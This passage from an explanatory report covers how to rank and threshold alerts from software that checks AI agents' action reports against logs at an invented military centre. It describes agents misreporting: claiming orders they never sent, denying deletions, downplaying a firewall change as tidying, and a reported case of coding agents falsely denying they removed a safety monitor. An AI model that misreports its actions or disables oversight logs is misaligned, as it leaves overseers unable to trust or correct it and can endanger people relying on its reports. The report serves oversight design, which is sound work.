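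Advani also weighted the classes in training, so the classifier's raw scores can be used to rank runs but not in the cost formula. Elkan gives a correction for a change of base rate, which is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is false divided by the probability that it is true. A detector trained as if half of all claims were false starts from odds of 1. If 7% are false, the odds are 7 to 93, or about 0.075, so each score's odds must be multiplied by 0.075. A score of 0.9, which is odds of 9, becomes odds of 0.68, or a probability of 40%. If only 0.7% of claims are false, the same score becomes a probability of 6%. With costs of 10 to 1, an alert is justified in the first case but not in the second.

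The correction assumes that only the base rate differs, so it can't undo other distortions. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) used a related method to recover probabilities from a weighted pneumonia detector, but the SMOTE review cites simulations in which recalibration did not always work.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that language-model judges express more confidence than their accuracy supports. If a judge assigns a 99% probability to an agent's claim that it finished its task, the estimated chance that the claim is false is 1%. That is below an alert threshold of 9.1%, so the claim raises no alert, even if judgments at that confidence level are wrong one time in five.

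Scores can also be right on average but wrong for each kind of claim. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector of AI failures whose probabilities were calibrated when all its benchmarks were pooled. Within a single benchmark, its average probability was typically off by 12.5 percentage points, even though it ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905. A reconciler could likewise score supply requests too high and relayed orders too low, and the errors would cancel in the total.

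People usually correct the scores by checking a sample of scored claims and adjusting the scores to match what they find. This is practical for a threshold of 9.1% but much harder for one of 0.1%. If one claim in a thousand is false in some group, officers would have to check 10,000 claims from it to find about ten false ones, which is at least 50 days' worth of the centre's relayed orders. The low thresholds needed for the most serious misses are therefore the hardest for a command to verify.

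### By cost, by number or by recall

A command that cannot estimate the harm from a miss can instead set its threshold by fixing the number of alerts, for example by taking the 100 highest-scored mismatches each day. This requires only a good ranking, but the decision on each claim then depends on the others, because each alert takes a place that another claim could have had. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such quotas from decisions that a command can make one claim at a time, which suit the cost formula.

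Alerts have to go out as claims arrive, so in practice people set the threshold at the score that would have produced the right number of alerts on past data. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) did this with a limit on false alerts, for a system that forecasts when a share price will start to rise explosively. The system caught 42.5% of episodes with 1.64 false alerts per share per year, or about 570 a year across the 350 shares in the study.

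The third method is to require a certain recall, such as 80%, and accept however many alerts result. It needs known misreports that resemble future ones. Abbasi and colleagues set a threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in their training data, but one of their detectors caught only 68% in the test.

Suppose a faulty software update makes the centre's agents misreport ten times as often, raising the base rate from 0.7% to 7%. The next table shows what each method would do with Advani's classifier if somebody notices and resets the thresholds. The cost figures are rough because Advani gives only three points on the curve.

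| Method | Alerts a day, before and after | Misreports missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of 10 to 1 | About 40, then about 400 | About 7 of 14, then about 15 of 140 |
| 100 alerts a day | 100, then 100 | About 5 of 14, then 69 of 140 |
| Recall of 72% | 116, then 200 | 4 of 14, then 39 of 140 |

Under the cost method, the change mostly affects the officers on watch, who would need about 67 hours a day to examine 400 alerts and have 16. With a fixed number of alerts, their workload stays the same, and the change instead affects the units that act on the 69 missed misreports. The only sign in the officers' queue that misses had increased would be that more of their alerts were real. Under a recall target, the officers have more work and the units act on more missed misreports. The target also counts every misreport equally, so a reconciler could meet it by catching false claims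 about stationery while missing false claims about orders.

When a detector deteriorates, resetting its threshold can restore the earlier alert rate but not the share of attacks it catches. Abbasi and colleagues gave their detectors sessions full of unfamiliar tools, and false alarms multiplied. After they reset the thresholds to bring the alert rate back to its earlier level, one detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27% at a 2% attack rate.

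### Claims that need different thresholds

Using one threshold for every claim is a mistake when some misses do far more harm than others, though all three methods can be applied that way. The cost formula shows why in Elkan's example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in customer annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%.

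Suppose that at the invented centre, missing a false report about printer paper does as much harm as one needless alert, and missing a false report about a relayed order does a thousand times as much. The right thresholds are then 50% for paper and 0.1% for orders. Suppose the command instead uses 9.1% for both, and that 100 order reports with mismatches each have a 5% chance of being false. None of them raises an alert, so about five false reports are missed, which is as harmful as 5,000 needless alerts. Checking all 100 would have produced only about 95 needless alerts. If 100 paper requests each have a 20% chance of being misreported, they all raise alerts, and the officers open about 80 needless ones to prevent about 20 misses that are each no more harmful than a needless alert. Lowering the shared threshold to 0.1% would raise alerts for the orders, but it would also send the two officers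 every paper request with more than a 0.1% chance of being misreported.

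## How can mismatches be ranked by the consequence of the claimed action?

The thresholds of 50% for printer paper and 0.1% for relayed orders were based on an assumed harm from each missed misreport. Somebody has to estimate that harm for every kind of claim the agents make. Estimating it from the danger of each action often gives the wrong answer.

### The action and the report of it

A false report of a low-risk action can cause serious harm when other people act on it. Relaying an order is about the safest thing an agent can do, since it only sends a message. Suppose a patrol is moving towards a road that its own side's artillery will shell at 09:00. At 08:10 an agent reports that it has relayed the order recalling the patrol, but it hasn't. The artillery staff read the report, conclude that the road is clear and go ahead with the shelling.

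A false report of a dangerous action can also do little harm. Deleting the only backup of a supply database is dangerous, but if an agent falsely reports that it deleted the backup, the centre loses only some disk space.

The severity of a mismatch depends largely on whether the agent claims an action or denies one. If it claims something it didn't do, the harm comes from the action not happening while other people assume it did. If it denies something it did do, the action can do its full damage, and nobody is looking for it. Deleting a backup and reporting that it was left alone is therefore a much worse misreport than falsely claiming to have deleted it. A reconciler that assigned severity only by type of action would treat the two alike. A false report of failure does a third kind of harm, because the usual response is to repeat the action. That could kill people if the action was a request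 for an air strike, but would only waste a truck trip if it was a request for fuel.

The severity of a false claim depends on who will act on it, how soon, whether anyone can undo the result, and whether another source will expose the error in time. A false claim about the recall order is severe by all four measures. The artillery staff will act on it within 50 minutes, nobody can call back a shell, and the patrol's next radio check is due at about 09:00, which may be too late. A false claim to have requested spare tyres is much less serious, because only the workshop is waiting for them, it needs them next week, a second request fixes the problem, and the storeman will notice that they haven't come.

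These answers depend on the situation as much as on the action. If the patrol's radio check had been due at 08:30, someone would probably have discovered the same false report with half an hour to spare. A command that draws up a severity list in January can record that relayed orders are usually serious, but it can't know then which of today's 200 has no backup.

### Probability times loss

A command can combine the reconciler's score and the harm by multiplying them:

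expected loss = p × L

Here p is the calibrated probability that the claim is false, and L is the expected loss if people believe a false claim. L should account for the chance that another source exposes the error in time. For example, if failing to recall a patrol would cause 2,000 units of harm, and there is an even chance that the radio check does so, L is 1,000. Any unit works if it is the same for every claim. In the next table, one unit is the harm from one supply request that nobody filed, and a host is a computer on the network.

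| The agent's claim | Probability that it is false | Loss if believed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It filed a supply request | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| It isolated an infected host | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| It relayed a recall order | 0.03 | 1,000 | 30 |

Ranking by probability puts the supply request first and the recall order last, and ranking by expected loss reverses that order. A cut-off at a probability of 0.1 would keep the supply request and the host but drop the recall order, which accounts for 30 of the 40.9 units of expected loss. An officer with time for one alert would prevent an average loss of 0.9 units by ranking on probability and 30 by ranking on expected loss.

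The cost-based threshold weighs this same quantity against the loss from a needless alert, so a command that has estimated losses for one purpose can use them for the other. With this ranking, though, the alert at the top of the queue will usually be a false alarm. In 97 of 100 cases like the recall order, the officer will find that the agent did send the order and the log entry was late. An officer who judges the ranking by how often its first alert is real will think that it doesn't work.

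### When the losses are guesses

The reconciler can check p against past claims, at least roughly. Nobody has a comparable record for L, so most of its values will be guesses.

Part of this ranking holds even if each of the three loss estimates is too high or too low by a factor of three. The expected loss would then be between 10 and 90 for the recall order, between 3.3 and 30 for the host, and between 0.3 and 2.7 for the supply request. The supply request comes last throughout these ranges, but the ranges for the recall order and the host overlap, so the score doesn't determine which of them an officer should open first. Errors in p can also make the order uncertain. If the recall claim has a 1% rather than a 3% chance of being false, its expected loss falls to 10 and it ties with the host. Officers would need to check a few hundred claims with similar mismatches to tell 1% from 3%, since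 300 such claims would include about three false ones at 1% and nine at 3%.

An average loss can also depend mostly on one unlikely outcome. The 50 units for the host could be such an average. Perhaps in 98% of cases an infected computer left on the network leads to a loss of about 10 units for cleaning up, and in 2% the intruder reaches the system that directs artillery, for a loss of 2,000. The average is then 9.8 + 40, or about 50, and four fifths of it comes from the 2% outcome. Nobody at the centre has any data on that probability, and if it should have been 4%, the average would be about 90.

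The score also fails when two claims describe messages that back each other up. Suppose one agent reports sending the recall by text message and another reports sending it by radio relay. Each claim has a low loss when scored separately, because the other message would probably get through. But if one fault stopped both agents from sending anything, the worst case of the day appears only as two low-ranked alerts. The reconciler would have to group claims about the same order before scoring them.

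### Strict severity tiers

Severity tiers avoid most of this arithmetic because officers clear every mismatch in the top tier before they open any in the next. The order of the queue doesn't depend on whether a probability is 1% or 3%, and nobody has to decide how many unfiled requests are as bad as a lost patrol.

The drawback of tiers is that a very weak mismatch in the top tier comes before a very strong one in the second. Suppose a bad link delays the log entries for 30 relayed orders, and each claim that an order was relayed has a 0.05% chance of being false. Checking these top-tier alerts takes one officer five hours, at ten minutes each. If each false claim would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the 30 alerts have a combined expected loss of 15. Meanwhile, a second-tier claim that a host was isolated has a 90% chance of being false and an expected loss of 45, but it waits until the afternoon.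 A minimum probability for each tier would keep the 30 alerts from going first, but the ranking would again depend on the small, hard-to-check probabilities that tiers were meant to avoid.

The American military has standard severity categories for hazards in equipment, but not for false reports. They appear in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The current version is a revision, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The 2012 text defines the four categories as follows, with a further criterion for environmental damage in each. Meeting any one criterion is enough to place a hazard in a category.

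| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

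A command could place each claim in these categories by working out what might happen if people believed it and it were false. The recall order would be catastrophic and the tyres negligible. But the criteria cover injury, money and the environment, not the mission. If an order to hold a bridge never arrived, the bridge could be lost and the failure could still count as negligible if nobody was hurt. The criteria also class a mishap as catastrophic if it *could* result in a death, and near a front line that applies to a large share of all orders. If most of the centre's 200 daily order reports are in the top tier, the categories won't help staff decide which of those to check first.

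The standard lets a programme use its own definitions with formal approval. For example, an Air Force supplement for the test complex AEDC merges the standard's Medium and Low risk levels into a single Low level, and a squadron commander can accept risks at that level. Because tier boundaries are local decisions, "Low" may mean different things at different headquarters.

For ordinary hazards, engineers combine the severity category with one of five probability levels, from Frequent to Improbable, and look up the risk level in a table. (A sixth level is for eliminated hazards.) For software, they replace probability with a grade for how much control the software has because, according to the Department of Defense text, the chance that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and can't be derived from historical data. The highest grade is for software that acts with no possibility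 of intervention, and the next is for software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene. Software that supplies information for critical decisions gets the third grade if several independent mechanisms back it up. Severity and control together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs before use.

These grades resemble two of the four factors that make a false claim harmful, the time left to intervene and the presence of another source. The objection to probabilities applies only partly to a reconciler, because its score is based on the evidence about one claim, not on the agent's failure rate. The objection is stronger after a software update, because the past claims used for calibration came from a different model.

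### Decision trees

A decision tree uses a short series of questions instead of multiplication. The best-known example in network security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps organisations decide which software flaws to repair first. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and CISA later built a version for government and critical infrastructure.

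An analyst using that version asks whether attackers already exploit the flaw, what it lets them do, and how far it affects essential functions. The answers lead, without a numerical loss at any step, to one of four outcomes, which SC Media's *New CISA guidance seeks to assist in vulnerability patching prioritization* lists as Track, Track*, Attend and Act. A flaw rated Track can wait for routine updates, while one rated Act needs repair as soon as possible.

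A similar tree for agents' claims might start with whether the record contradicts the claim, is missing and overdue, or is missing but still within its usual delay. It would then branch on whether anyone will act on the claim within the hour, whether they can undo the result, and whether another source will expose an error first. A commander could read and approve every path through such a tree, and an officer could explain afterwards why one alert came before another, which is harder to do with a numeric score such as 30.

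The tree can still produce the same error as the 0.1 cut-off. The recall order has only a 3% chance of being a misreport because its log entry is probably just late. If every record still within its usual delay goes straight to Track, the recall order goes there too, with no check for harm. The branches for weak evidence therefore need the questions about harm too.

CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises organisations to adapt SSVC without changing its questions, their definitions or the permitted answers, because teams tend to understand the same term slightly differently. A command would need new questions, since those about software flaws don't fit reports, but it could apply the same principle by writing one set of definitions for all its watch floors. Even careful definitions can set different thresholds. The highest level of physical harm in CISA's *SSVC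 Calculator*, an early prototype, requires that multiple deaths be likely, whereas one possible death is enough for the top category in MIL-STD-882E.

### The case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that turns a severity category and a probability level into a risk level. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the most influential criticism of these tables, analysed their mathematical properties and found that they rank risks poorly.

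Part of the trouble is that a matrix can give the same rating to hazards with different risks. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The probability levels in MIL-STD-882E describe how often a mishap occurs over the life of a piece of equipment, so they fit single claims only loosely. But suppose a command applies the standard's matrix to the three alerts, and calls the recall order catastrophic and remote, the host critical and occasional, and the supply request negligible and frequent. The matrix rates them Serious, Serious and Medium. It correctly ranks the supply request below the other two but ties those two, although one has three times the expected loss of the other.

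A matrix can also rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. The standard rates a catastrophic mishap as at least a Medium risk even when it is Improbable, which generally means a chance below one in a million. A $10 million loss with a chance of one in two million is therefore at least Medium, though its expected cost is $5. A negligible mishap that is Occasional is rated Low. If it costs $90,000 and has a chance of only one in a thousand, much less than the standard's wording suggests, its expected cost is still $90.

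Reversals become common when serious events are rare and minor ones frequent. Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than ranking at random. For example, a matrix might have two levels on each side, with probability and severity both running from 0 to 1 and "high" meaning above 0.5. It rates a risk Medium if one of the two is high and Low if neither is. If probability and severity always add up to 0.75, a risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is Medium, with an expected loss of 0.065. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is Low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every Medium risk on that line has a smaller expected loss than every Low one, so the matrix gets all of these comparisons wrong, while random ranking would get half of them right on average.

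Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof in plain terms, notes that this pattern is quite common in practice. The three alerts fit it, since the most serious claim is the least likely to be false. Agents' claims in general may well fit it too, if commands put their most reliable tools and tightest controls on the most serious actions.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) supports Cox's criticisms and focuses on scales that rank categories without fixing the distance between them. On such a scale, category 1 is worse than category 2 by an unspecified amount, so multiplying the numbers is meaningless. A review of 30 papers that use risk matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, lists inconsistency in which risks people accept among the known flaws and describes three more that it presents as previously unrecognised.

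Defenders mostly reply that people use matrices badly. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that a matrix helps a group discuss its risks in consistent terms and concentrate on the largest, but concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Replying to Cox, Talbot objects that the paper's only table of consequences is a poor example of how to define them. Better definitions would reduce disagreement between users, but they wouldn't remove the ties or reversals, which come from dividing a continuous scale into a few boxes. A defender could also say that the $5 catastrophe should come first, because a commander may want to give disasters more weight than they get in an average. That preference is reasonable, but a command can state it openly by assigning disasters a larger loss.

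A more constructive answer is to keep the matrix and change its inputs. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes how to set public hazard warning levels from a probabilistic forecast of severity and evaluate the warnings afterwards. A reconciler could do something similar because it already produces probabilities.

Talbot's defence suits a workshop where a dozen people discuss thirty risks over an afternoon, but not software that sorts a hundred mismatches a day with no discussion. Turning a probability of 0.03 into the word "remote" also discards information the reconciler has. Coarse categories are easier to defend for severity, where the estimates are so rough that they may support only four levels. But Cox's objection to subjective ratings applies to a guessed loss of 1,000 as much as to the word "catastrophic".

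A command could test the methods against each other. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of alert sorting in network security, recommends comparing any ranking with a plain ranking by severity, and counting only as many alerts as the analysts can handle. The invented centre could do this using past days on which officers later established the truth. Each method would choose 96 alerts a day, and the centre would add up the harm each would have prevented. Officers who hadn't seen the loss table would have to grade the harm, because otherwise the test would use the same guesses to rank the alerts and to mark the ranking, which would favour the expected-loss score.

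### Severity from the record

The reconciler shouldn't take severity from the agent's wording, however a command expresses it, because a misreport can easily make an action look smaller than it was. If an agent deletes the firewall rule that kept a hostile network out and reports that it "tidied up some old firewall rules", software that reads the sentence will classify the action as housekeeping. The claims that most need checking would then get a low priority because of the same wording that makes them false. An agent can also overstate severity, for example by describing a paper request as urgent and critical, which wastes time.

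Wording can still help to estimate p, as it does for classifiers that count words, but severity should come from the tool, the permission it used and the target, which the agent doesn't write. A call to the messaging tool that sends an order template to an infantry company belongs in the top tier, while a note to the canteen sent with the same tool belongs in the bottom one. Reading a firewall's settings and changing them require different permissions, so the permission distinguishes a harmless query from a serious change even when the agent calls both a "check".

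The worst mismatches complicate this rule, because an order an agent never sent leaves no entry in the messaging log. The severity must then come from records made before the report: the task the command's system gave the agent, the permissions that came with it, and the intended recipient. If nobody logged the task, the reconciler can assume the most serious action the agent's permissions allow. This will rank too many alerts too high for agents with broad permissions, which is another reason to keep permissions narrow.

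Sometimes the claim and the record disagree about what the agent acted on. An agent might report isolating host 14, a print server, when the log shows that it isolated host 41, which passes target coordinates to the artillery. Ranking this mismatch by the claimed host would make a serious action look trivial. Ranking it by the more critical of the two hosts does little harm if the claim is true and avoids a serious mistake if it is false.

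Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face a steady stream of low-value alerts start to skim by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' scores, which creates blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. A wrong severity label can therefore do more damage than a wrong place in the queue, because an officer may never open the alert.

### Actions that no report mentions

An unreported action has no claim that could be false, but a command can still calculate an expected loss for it. The probability is then the chance that the people who rely on the old state of affairs don't know about the change, and the loss is the harm done while they don't know.

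The agent in the firewall example added one rule and deleted another. If there is a 60% chance that the network staff never heard about the deletion, and leaving them unaware would cause a loss of 40 units, the expected loss is 24 units. That ranks the deletion below the recall order and above the infected host. The thousands of files that agents open each day would have expected losses close to zero and rank last, provided that the reconciler can distinguish opening a public manual from opening a list of informants. The tool, the permission and the target again provide that information.

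Denying an action is worse than leaving it out of the report. A careful officer may still check the firewall log if the agent omits the deletion, but a statement that it made no other changes gives the officer a reason not to look. The deletion is then more likely to go unnoticed, and anyone who does find it is likely to find it later.

Changes to safeguards need a higher severity than their immediate effects suggest, because a safeguard is often the other source that would expose later errors in time. Organisations may not rate them that way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, on the company's October 2026 disclosure, reports that an agent falsely denied removing a safety monitor, and that OpenAI did not give the denial its top severity level, the only one that pages its security team at once. At the invented centre, the reconciler catches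 16 of the day's 20 misreports. If an agent switched off the logs that the reconciler reads, it would do no immediate damage, but the centre would miss those 16 every day until somebody noticed.

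## How many alerts can people review well, and can software clear the rest?

The invented centre's review capacity of 96 alerts a day assumes that officers stay equally careful throughout a shift, and that they review alerts that are nearly always needless as carefully as alerts that are usually right. Psychologists have tested the second assumption, mostly on students doing simple screen tasks, and have some field data from air traffic control. Network security teams have tried using software for part of the sorting. Neither group studied alerts about AI agents' reports, so their results apply only loosely here.

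### How false alarms change behaviour

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after many have turned out to be false. Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is leaving things alone when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, while missed problems should reduce reliance. An officer who finds that most alerts are needless has reason to doubt the next alert, but no reason to doubt the claims that didn't raise an alert.

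Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to stop a ball drifting out of a box while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the needle left a permitted range. The range changed every 30 seconds, and reading the gauge took mental arithmetic. One group had no help, and the others had a voice alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone version caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The miss-prone version caught 8 failures and gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

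Students with the false-alarm-prone version took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. Those with the false-alarm-prone version had apparently learned to check the gauge before believing the alarm. This let them reject about two thirds of the false alarms, but overall they distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than the students with no alarm.

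The false alarms also hurt performance when the alarm was silent. This version never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. They evidently kept looking at it, because even in trials with no failures or alarms they controlled the ball worse than the group with the perfect alarm. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, found that frequent false alerts drew drone pilots' eyes to the raw gauges and away from their other work. Misses did more limited harm. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed by watching the gauge, though their joystick control suffered.

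A real reconciler makes both kinds of error. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested cues that could be wrong in either direction. Its 60 students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", then looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of numbers. In two of the groups, 90% of the green cues were correct. The group whose red cues were 95% correct used the green cues, but in the group whose red cues were only 75% correct, the green cues had no measurable effect on students' answers. Making the green cues less accurate did not change how students responded to the red ones.

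If officers behave like these students, needless alerts will also reduce their trust in claims that raised no alert, and they will use part of their review capacity to recheck those claims. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because Dixon and colleagues had only eight students in each group. Wiczorek and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a few misses cut reliance sharply, while compliance fell only after a larger rise in false alarms.

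The best field test found no cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close. Across five facilities, 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often turned an aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers constantly watch the same aircraft on radar, so the alert mostly confirms what they know. A watch officer who first learns of an unsent order from the reconciler has no such prior knowledge to rely on.

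Experienced controllers also get many alerts they don't need. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the centres that handle aircraft between airports. They inferred this from how long each alert lasted and whether and when a controller responded. An alert that a controller wrongly ignored could therefore have counted as a nuisance, which would inflate these percentages and hide the controller's mistake.

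### Why people miss rare things

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if no alarm has misled them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

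Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. When another laboratory let searchers correct their last answer, they caught their own mistakes, which suggests that they had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. An undo button would help if the cause is hasty key presses, and shorter shifts would help if it is mind wandering. Neither explanation seems complete. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched for two kinds of target at once, and they missed the rarer kind more often and found it later. General inattention should have affected both kinds equally.

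Other experiments have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the displays had one and 40% when a tenth did. Misses were much more common for extremely rare items in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game where players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had little practice at recognising the rarest items, as officers would with the rarest misreports.

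### What this means for the watch officer

The reconciler protects officers from some of this. Only 1% of the centre's claims are false, but 16% of its alerts are about false claims, so an officer who reads alerts finds a misreport far more often than one who reads every claim.

Ranking by expected loss partly undoes that protection, because alerts at the top, like the one about the recall order, may have only a 3% chance of being real. At that rate, an officer who opens 40 of them in a row has about a 30% chance of finding only late logs. The officer will then naturally assume the forty-first is another late log, and may close it without ringing the unit. So officers learn to expect false alarms from the alerts with the most at stake. The experiments are only loosely comparable, since an alert shows the officer where to look and a picture of luggage doesn't, but the officer still has to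 decide whether to believe the usual explanation.

Raising more alerts can therefore lead to fewer corrections. Suppose the reconciler flags 16 of the day's 20 misreports and officers recognise 90% of those, so they correct about 14. If a lower threshold flags 18 but triples the queue, and the hurried officers recognise only 70%, they correct about 13. The percentages are invented, but a command that judges thresholds by the reconciler's recall alone would count the lower threshold as an improvement.

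No experiment gives a safe number of alerts per shift, but the survey of alert sorting in network security by Ndichu and colleagues offers a way to define one. It measures the decline in quality as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy some hours later, and it separately counts the alerts on which nobody makes a decision. A command could set a limit for each measure and stop adding alerts when officers exceed either limit. The survey's cited evidence that quality declines this way in security teams is largely analysts' own impressions, so the command would have to measure the decline itself, using alerts whose correct answers it already knows.

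Planting known cases may also keep officers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed in searches with a known target and told people afterwards whether they had found it. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted target was of the same kind as the rare one. Eye tracking showed that the planted searches steered people towards the planted target's features and did not make them inspect more items, so planted fuel misreports would probably do little to help an officer notice an unsent order. Incentives may help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people for a target reduced the effect of its rarity, which is some reason to show officers how serious each claim is.

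### Grades, groups and layout

A two-state alert looks the same whether the mismatch scored 0.61 or 0.99. A graded alert would show the strength of the evidence and the severity separately, for example "3% chance the report is false, catastrophic if so". An officer who has just traced 40 such alerts to late logs would then know that this is unsurprising at a 3% grade, and would have less reason to conclude that the reconciler is broken. The alarms in both student experiments had only two states, so neither experiment shows that grades help. Grades also depend on calibrated scores. If reports graded 3% are really false 15% of the time, officers would learn to take those alerts too lightly.

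The evidence for grouping alerts is more direct. DeepCASE, a system that Ndichu and colleagues review, groups security events that occur in similar contexts, so an analyst judges each group once instead of every event. In tests on real company data and synthetic data, its developers reported that it cut analysts' work by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Ndichu and colleagues warn that the system needs time to build up labelled groups, and that an attacker could in theory insert events to disguise an attack.

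At the centre, a broken link might delay the log entries for 30 relayed orders. One alert with 30 lines is better than 30 alerts, because the officer needs only one call to learn that the link is down. But the broken link doesn't prove that the agent sent all 30 orders, so each line should stay open until its own entry arrives. If 29 entries come in when the link recovers, the one line left is the order that the agent never sent. An officer who closed the whole group with one click would miss that order.

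The features used for grouping can also be too coarse. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, described 74,909 real security alerts by seven features, such as alert category and time of day, which produced only 503 distinct patterns. Software that sorts by those features alone must give every alert in a pattern the same score, including a real threat that shares its pattern with hundreds of harmless events.

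Showing the claim and the record side by side saves the officer from searching for the evidence, but it helps only if the two are easy to compare. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment could see the gauge throughout and still accepted 35% of the false alarms, perhaps because the gauge was hard to read. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, students who had both the cue and the blurred image did worse than if they had copied the cue. For the fuel request, a good alert would put "4,000 litres" directly above "400 litres", in the same units, with the matching fields greyed out. If the record is hard to interpret, an officer who uses it to overrule the reconciler's score may do worse than the score alone. Neither experiment compared two layouts, so a command would have to test its own.

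### Software that closes alerts

Better presentation will not cut 17 hours of reviewing to five. The other option is to let a second program close some alerts before an officer sees them. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders, have the most experience with this. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

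Their survey covers 119 publications from 2015 to 2026, including 87 core studies with measured results. Few of those tested a system in a working centre with real analysts. Most used public test data or simulations, which tend to make a system look better than it would in practice, particularly if the researchers shuffle old and new alerts together so that the software trains on alerts newer than those it is tested on. The usual aim is to close as many alerts as possible while missing less than a fixed share of real threats, typically 2% in live systems. For the invented centre's 16 real alerts a day, 2% would mean missing one misreport about every three days.

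In the survey's most impressive field result, a 2021 system caught 99.598% of highly critical alerts and wrongly flagged 0.001% of the others. If a command could count on those rates, it could hand most of its queue to software. But the result comes from a single company, the features the system used are not public, and four of the survey's five authors built it.

Accuracy on critical alerts is a much more useful measure than overall accuracy. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, report that their system graded the risk of 94.2% of alerts correctly, but that figure doesn't show how many critical alerts it graded as low. If 1% of alerts are critical, a program that grades all the critical alerts as low and all the others correctly is 99% accurate.

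### A model that did worse than counting

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, reports a clear failure in a test of a small, security-specialised language model on 1.59 million alerts from six environments. Software first grouped the alerts by computer, alert type and five-minute period. This produced 47,064 groups, of which 1,621 belonged to known attacks. The model then chose about a quarter of each hour's groups for review.

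It kept 6.0% of the attack groups. Choosing groups at random would have kept about 25%, and ranking them by a simple count kept 42.4%. Much larger models kept at most 8.1%, even when allowed to write longer answers.

The models probably did badly because they saw only the type of alert and a rough count, which left 181 distinct descriptions for all 47,064 groups. The test shows that a plausible-looking sorter can be much worse than no sorter, and that nobody would know without running the simple count beside it. Because the models had so little information, it doesn't show that language models can't sort alerts. The low percentage also makes the harm look somewhat worse than it was, since a single alert may be enough to start an investigation. One of the larger models kept only 7.8% of the attack groups, but those included at least one from 30 of the 48 attack stages.

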